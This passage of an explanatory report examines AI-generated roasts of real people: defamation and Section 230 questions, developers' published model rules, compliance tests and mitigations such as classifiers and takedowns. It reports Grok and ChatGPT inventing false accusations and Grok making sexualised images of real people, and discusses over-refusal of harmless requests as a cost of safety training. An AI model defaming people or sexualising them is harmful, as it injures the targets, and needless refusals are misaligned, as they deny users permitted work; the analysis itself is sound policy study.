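A person whom Grok falsely accused in public would have a stronger case than Walters had. Many people could read the accusation, most without having seen a warning, and some would know the target. A politician would still have serious difficulty proving fault, because the company rarely knows what Grok is about to write, so it is hard to show that it knew a particular sentence was false. A target who reported the post and got no response could argue that the company was reckless from then on. Some companies prefer to settle such claims, as Meta did with the activist Robby Starbuck after its AI falsely linked him to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, according to The Next Web.

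### Whether Section 230 covers generated text

Even if a target has a good claim, an American company may try to rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. The law does not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provides. For example, X can't normally be sued for a defamatory post that a user wrote. But the law does not protect anyone who is "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

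The argument for protecting chatbots from liability is that they respond to users and build their answers from material other people wrote. On this view, the person who requests a roast provides its content, and Grok is a tool like a search engine. The argument is most plausible when the requester supplies the allegation and the model only repeats it.

The case against Section 230 protection is stronger when the model adds anything. If a user asks for a joke about a minister and Grok invents a bribe, no other person provided that claim. American courts have long denied protection to services that contribute materially to what makes content unlawful, and inventing the falsehood seems a clear example. During a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content goes beyond selecting or organising other people's material and would not be protected. His remark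 isn't binding, and the case was about recommendations. OpenAI didn't rely on Section 230 in the Walters case, and the higher courts don't appear to have settled the question.

The law protects users as well as services, so someone who reposts Grok's false allegation can argue that Grok's developer provided it, while the developer argues that the person who requested the roast did. The person who only reposted it has the better argument. A requester who asked for that specific allegation helped to create it and would probably have less protection.

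### One minister, three posts, three legal systems

Suppose that a user of X publicly asks Grok to roast a finance minister, who lives in the country whose law applies. Grok posts a crude opinion that she is useless, with a sexist obscenity attached. It also posts a false allegation that a bank bribed her, and a realistic picture of her naked. The likely results are as follows:

| | Crude opinion | False allegation | Sexualised picture |
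|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Probably insult | Defamation, or slander if the offender knew it was false | Probably insult |
| England | Usually lawful | Libel, if it causes or is likely to cause serious harm to her reputation | A crime to create or request, and perhaps a privacy claim against the company |
| United States | Protected speech | Defamation, if she can prove actual malice | A federal crime to publish knowingly, in most such cases |

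The countries differ most in how they treat the obscenity. Swiss prosecutors could pursue the requester for it, as they may be doing in Keller-Sutter's case. English prosecutors can charge people for sending grossly offensive messages, but the threshold is high and political speech gets some latitude. Repeated abuse could amount to harassment. In the United States, a claim over the obscenity fails under *Falwell*.

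The bribery allegation is in principle unlawful in all three countries, but it may be hard to hold anyone responsible for it. If the requester invented the bribe and told Grok to use it, he is an obvious defendant everywhere. If he asked only for a vulgar joke and Grok made up the bribe, he may not have intended to accuse the minister of anything, and the company is the more natural defendant. England gives website operators a defence to libel if they show that they didn't post the statement, but that would be hard when the post came from Grok's own account. In the United States, the minister could lose because neither the requester nor anyone at the company knew that the statement was false.

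Swiss law deals with the picture partly through the old offence of insult, which expressly covers images. England has newer offences of creating an intimate image of an adult without consent and of requesting one, though a picture of the minister in a bikini might or might not be revealing enough to count as intimate. The American Take It Down Act of 2025 punishes people who knowingly publish such images, including realistic fakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act doesn't cover the bikini picture, and a crude cartoon that nobody could mistake for a photograph would have a good claim to protection as parody.

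A minister who wins in Switzerland or England may still struggle to collect from a company in the United States. A 2010 law bars American courts from enforcing most foreign defamation judgments that American free-speech rules would not have allowed. The law defines defamation broadly, including some claims about emotional distress, so SpaceXSI could also try to use it against a privacy judgment for Asato.

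## Which rules and design choices limit abusive roasts, and what do they cost?

Many abusive roasts are legal, so targets depend heavily for protection on the rules developers write for their models and the checks they build around them. Most of these measures also block some roasts that few people would object to, such as jokes for a leaving party. Developers have published a lot about what their models should do, but very little about how often each measure blocks cruel or harmless roasts.

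### OpenAI's rule against abuse

OpenAI's Model Spec has a rule titled "Don't engage in abuse". The wording used before OpenAI rewrote the document in October 2026 covers gratuitous abuse, harassment or negativity toward "individuals", so it protects third parties as well as the user. In one example, a user complains about a coworker's slow typing. The model should sympathise with the user, but a sarcastic joke about the coworker breaks the rule.

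The rule no longer applies, however, if a user explicitly asks for abuse and no other rule forbids it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* ranks the levels of authority, from strongest to weakest, as root, system, developer (a business that builds a product on OpenAI's model), user and guideline. Nobody can override a root rule in conversation, but the rule against abuse is only at user level, so a user can override it. It therefore protects the coworker while the user only complains about him, but not once the user asks for a roast of him.

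OpenAI may not have had third-party roasts in mind. The case it described in March 2026 and the rule's own example are both self-roasts. In the example, a short, balding computer science professor asks to be roasted, and the model breaks the rules if it refuses. But the rule's wording doesn't limit the exception to self-roasts. OpenAI's general reason for having few unbreakable rules is that it doesn't want to restrict intellectual freedom more than necessary, which is a better argument for letting people mock a government than for letting them mock a coworker.

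Stronger rules still limit what a roast can contain. A root rule forbids content that demeans people for their race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability or similar traits. Another protects private information, even when available online. A system rule restricts erotica, and OpenAI says it will strictly prohibit sexual deepfakes.

OpenAI's October 2026 rewrite of its Model Spec may have slightly improved protection for people targeted by roasts. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces a document organised around five values. One is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI also added a default about following social norms. Both changes are reasons for a model to be cautious about insulting a stranger.

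The rule about abuse probably still works as it did before OpenAI updated its Model Spec. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found that the order of authority was essentially unchanged and that users could still explicitly override user-level rules. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about difficult cases. An example of a third-party roast would help. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the new balance, so someone could suggest one.

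### Rules at Meta, Anthropic, Google and xAI

Meta's internal standards for its chatbots, which Reuters reported on in August 2025, barred hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people on the basis of protected characteristics. Under this exception, a chatbot could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, which OpenAI's root rule forbids.

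The standards also let the chatbot write false stories about real people if it said the stories were untrue. One example was a story claiming that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection. Such a disclaimer does little to protect the target once somebody copies the story without it. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed passages about romantic conversations with children, but Reuters reported that the company had not revised the other passages the news agency had asked about.

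Anthropic's usage policy that took effect in September 2025 forbids using its Claude models to shame, humiliate or bully individuals, or to celebrate their suffering. The ban on celebrating suffering fits jokes about a football disaster well. Anthropic also trains Claude on a constitution, which Mowshowitz contrasts with OpenAI's document because it emphasises character more than rules. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should consider, among other things, whether a harm falls only on people who have consented to it. Unlike OpenAI's rule, this distinguishes self-roasts from third-party roasts. But Claude has to weigh consent against other considerations, so its behaviour is harder to predict.

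Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, as revised in December 2024, forbids harassment, bullying and "the insulting of others". Taken literally, this bans every roast of another person but not self-roasts. Google allows exceptions for artistic and some other purposes, and where the public benefit outweighs the harm, so satire of a politician can still be allowed. The policy's wording is much stricter than that of OpenAI's rule, yet Gemini 3 gave unsafe answers more often than Grok did in *SSP-Bench*.

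xAI's acceptable use policy, as it stood in January 2026, forbade users to depict real people in a pornographic manner. For ordinary mockery, it relied mostly on general instructions to obey the law and not to harm people. The sexualised pictures that Grok made that month show how little a policy for users achieves if the model will do what the policy forbids.

OpenAI also has separate usage policies, which prohibit harassment and defamation. ChatGPT may therefore write a roast that the requester is not allowed to send. OpenAI accepts this kind of mismatch because many misuses depend on what people do with a text afterwards, which the model can't see. OpenAI relies on monitoring and other checks outside the model to catch such misuse.

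### Five requests under the rules

The table gives the likely results of five roast requests under the published rules. The targets are the user, a friend who has supposedly agreed, a minister's policy, the minister's body, and a classmate. These results are inferences from the rules' wording, since nobody seems to have published a test of all five requests on current models.

| Target of the roast | OpenAI's Model Spec | Other developers' rules |
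|---|---|---|
| The requester | Allowed | No clear objection |
| A friend said to have agreed | Allowed, with or without the friend's agreement | Google's wording forbids it unless an exception applies, and Anthropic's constitution gives weight to consent |
| A minister's policy | Allowed | Probably allowed as satire |
| A minister's body | Allowed for hair or height, but not for sex, race or disability | Anthropic's ban on humiliating people may cover more of it |
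| A classmate | Forbidden for protected traits, but otherwise no clear bar | Google and Anthropic forbid bullying |

The self-roast is the easiest case, except when the requester seems to be at risk of self-harm. OpenAI's root rules then require a supportive answer. A roast that used months of someone's confessions of worthlessness would be hard to reconcile with those rules, even if the person had asked for it.

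The friend's case shows that OpenAI's rule does not depend on consent. A requester gets the same permission whether they say the friend agreed to the roast or admit that the friend would hate it. The new value of care might lead a model to treat the two requests differently, but the old wording does not require it to.

Roasting the minister's policy raises few problems unless the model invents a bribe to explain it. Whether OpenAI's rules allow a roast of her body depends on the joke. The professor example shows that height and baldness are acceptable subjects, but sexist abuse of the kind Karin Keller-Sutter complained about breaks the root rule. A joke about a minister's weight would probably be acceptable, even though it has nothing to do with how she governs.

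Roasting a classmate is the most worrying case. In one Model Spec example, a user wants new taunts for a gay pupil, and the model refuses to mock the pupil's identity. If the same user asked for taunts about the pupil's clothes or shyness, the root rule would not apply, and the explicit request would lift the rule against abuse. The model might still refuse because the user has described bullying, but this depends on its judgment.

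OpenAI introduced extra rules for users aged 13 to 17 in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). Because the rules depend on the user's age, they protect a teenager who asks for a roast more directly than the classmate being roasted. OpenAI's summary of what the model should refuse to do with teenagers lists self-harm, sexualised or violent role-play, dangerous activities and drug misuse, but not mockery of other pupils.

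OpenAI could close most of this gap by letting users waive the rule only for themselves and separately permitting satire of how public figures use their power. The rule would then still protect the classmate and the coworker. The main drawback is that the model would have to refuse the friend's birthday roast, soften it, or take the requester's word that the friend consents.

### How closely models follow the rules

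*SpecEval* (2025) describes an audit of 16 models from six developers. A program turned published rules into test requests, and language models judged the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's constitution, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79%. OpenAI's models did relatively well at avoiding judgemental refusals, which should help with self-roasts. These models are old now, and Anthropic has since replaced the constitution used in the test.

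*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), a more recent test by OpenAI itself, used 596 short conversations to cover 225 points in the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking gave each answer five scores from 1 to 7, and the answer passed if the median score was 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the tests, GPT-5 Thinking 89%, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

The test averages fewer than three conversations per point, too few to give a reliable rate for a single rule, and the published results don't include a rate for abuse. The conversations are simple, everyday and text-only, and nobody in them tries to trick the model, uploads a photograph of a colleague or asks again after a refusal. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they aren't weighted by how important each rule is or how often it comes up.

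A bigger problem with using these scores to judge roasts is that a model that writes a cruel roast of a coworker on request may be fully complying with OpenAI's rule. Higher compliance would then mean fewer unprompted insults and fewer refused self-roasts, but it wouldn't protect the coworker from a user who asks for such a roast.

### Training on borderline examples

The most direct way to change what a model writes is to train it on pairs of similar requests that call for different answers. For instance, graders could prefer a full roast when the target is the requester and a milder one when the target is the requester's former partner. These pairs train the model to base its answer on the difference between the requests rather than on the word "roast".

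The examples need contrasts because extra safety data can lead a model to refuse harmless requests, as it did with the comedy roast in the Llama 2 experiment. In 2023, a Llama 2 model also refused more than a third of the requests in XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of training on pairs of roasts, so the case for such training rests on how models learn other distinctions.

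A model can also give a gentler answer instead of refusing. OpenAI adopted this approach in September 2025 and calls it "safe completion". In a roast, the model could joke about a colleague's endless meetings and leave out her weight. Some users will find the result bland, and a model that learns to soften everything will disappoint people who want a harsh roast of themselves.

Developers could also train models not to end a roast by offering a crueller one. In March 2026 OpenAI reduced "teaser-style phrasing" in one of its models, apparently to improve the tone of its answers in general. People who request roasts would lose almost nothing from this change, since they could still ask for a harsher version.

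### Checks on who the target is

A chatbot could ask whether the roast is about the user and, if not, whether the target has agreed. This is easy to do, but people can lie. Under OpenAI's rules on political persuasion, the model should not tailor political arguments even to the user's own situation, because someone could pose as the person they want to manipulate. A user could just as easily describe a colleague in the first person and ask for a "self-roast".

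In its rules on illegal activity, OpenAI also says the model should never ask about a user's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. This avoids interrogating innocent people, and the same reasoning would count against asking everyone who requests a roast for proof of consent.

X has a better option because it knows which account requested the roast. It could let Grok roast that account freely but withhold a roast of anyone else until that person agrees. The signs on r/RoastMe are also meant to show that the target has agreed, although there is no count of how many fakes get through.

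If X required every target to accept a roast, politicians could veto satire, so X would need an exception for public figures. It would then have to decide whether a local councillor or a teenager with 50,000 followers counts as one. It could also mistake a private person for a minister with the same name. Checking faces would prevent some of these errors, but X would have to identify people from their photographs, which many targets would dislike more than being roasted.

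### Output classifiers

A classifier scores the model's answer for abuse before the user sees it and blocks the answer if the score is too high. Unlike a filter on requests, it can catch abuse that doesn't appear in the request.

The best evidence that classifiers can work comes from a different subject, help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. In early 2025, Anthropic tested classifiers designed to detect such help. They cut the success rate of attempts to trick the model from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points. Running them took about 24% more computation.

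Insults are much harder to define than instructions for a weapon. In 2021 Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes ran tweets by American drag queens and other accounts, including those of white nationalists, through Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier. Some drag queens got higher toxicity scores than the white nationalists. Drag queens use mock insults to show affection, but the classifier scored the words without accounting for the relationship between the people involved.

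A classifier would therefore block many friendly roasts while missing some politely worded lies. It should do better with narrower categories, such as sexual remarks about a named person or jokes about that person's death, but it would still block some reporting and political satire. Detecting a false accusation requires checking the facts rather than scoring the tone.

### Stricter rules for public replies

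A developer can give the same model different instructions for a public account and a private chat, as xAI already does with Grok. The company could allow harsh roasts in the app and have Grok decline them in threads on X, where the target's friends and colleagues may be reading.

No one has published a comparison of roasts under the two kinds of rules. The nearest evidence is that the number of Grok's images on X fell sharply after the platform limited them to paying users, even though other people could still make them elsewhere. This suggests that many people give up when a request takes more effort. However, the change restricted who could ask, not what Grok could generate, and people may behave differently with text.

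The main drawback of a strict rule is that it would limit public satire. Grok couldn't mock a prime minister in the place where people argue about politics. The rule also wouldn't stop people from posting screenshots of roasts they requested in private.

X could instead send the roast privately to the requester, who would have to post it under their own name. People could still publish satire, but readers would see a person's name on it rather than that of a supposedly neutral machine. The requester would also have to read the insult before publishing it, which might make some people reconsider. Mowshowitz quotes a similar idea from the new Model Spec, in which the model can help a user reflect before sending an angry email. The extra step would take away some of the fun of a quick reply, though that is partly intended.

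### Limits on editing photographs

Image tools can refuse to change a real person's clothing or body, or to put the person in a degrading scene. This is feasible, since other chatbots refused in Reuters' test. Grok kept producing images of people in leotards, which shows the weakness of defining the problem by clothing.

A rule about clothing also blocks harmless edits, such as a swimwear shop's pictures of a model it has hired. A rule against degrading scenes addresses the problem more directly but is harder to apply, because it would have to allow a cartoon of a president as a baby and forbid a realistic picture of a pupil in a nappy.

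Under Meta's internal standards, if a user asked for a picture of Taylor Swift topless, covering her breasts with her hands, the system could instead show her holding an enormous fish. This removes the sexual element without lecturing the user. But Swift hasn't consented to the substitute picture either, and a private person might still find such a picture humiliating.

X could also let only the person who posted a photograph ask Grok to edit it. This would have stopped the strangers who altered Julie Yukari's picture, unless they had saved and reposted it. It would also stop people from using Grok to make harmless memes from one another's photographs. Since people who call on Grok in replies are rarely the original posters, the rule could affect a large share of edits on X.

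### Likeness opt-outs and blocked names

An opt-out lets people tell a developer not to depict them. When OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, it allowed public figures to opt out. Sora instead required living people's permission before depicting them.

An objection may come too late, as it did for the videos of Martin Luther King Jr. Requiring permission in advance protects even people who have never heard of the tool, including most private people. But it also prevents people from making a realistic satirical video of a politician who refuses, although they could still write a sketch or draw a cartoon.

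Opt-outs for text are cruder. In late 2024 users discovered that ChatGPT broke off its answer whenever it was about to write certain names. They included Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. ChatGPT had earlier invented serious accusations against both men. It also blocked the name David Mayer, which OpenAI described as a mistake by one of its tools. A block like this stops roasts that use the name, but it also stops corrections, ordinary biographies and answers about anyone else with the same name. A user could get around it by describing the target without naming them.

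### Removal after a complaint

Removal is the last resort, because the target has to find the roast and report it, and other people may have read it by then. How well it works depends heavily on which rule the target invokes. In a 2024 study, Qiwei and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude images of invented people on X. Within 25 hours, X had removed all 25 images that they reported as copyright violations. After three weeks, it had removed none of the 25 that they reported under its own policy against non-consensual nudity.

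The difference suggests that platforms respond faster when the law gives them a strong reason to. Since May 2026, platforms have had to meet an American deadline of 48 hours for intimate images, which may have changed how X responds to that kind of complaint. The deadline doesn't cover written insults or humiliating pictures of people who are fully dressed. Targets of those still depend on X's own rules and on someone at the company reading their complaint.

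Deleting roasts before checking complaints gives politicians an easy way to suppress jokes about themselves. X could reduce this risk by hiding disputed roasts of private people immediately, but leaving up those about an official's conduct until someone has reviewed them. It should also keep copies of what it deletes, so that targets still have evidence for legal claims and others can check what the model wrote and whether the complaint was fair.
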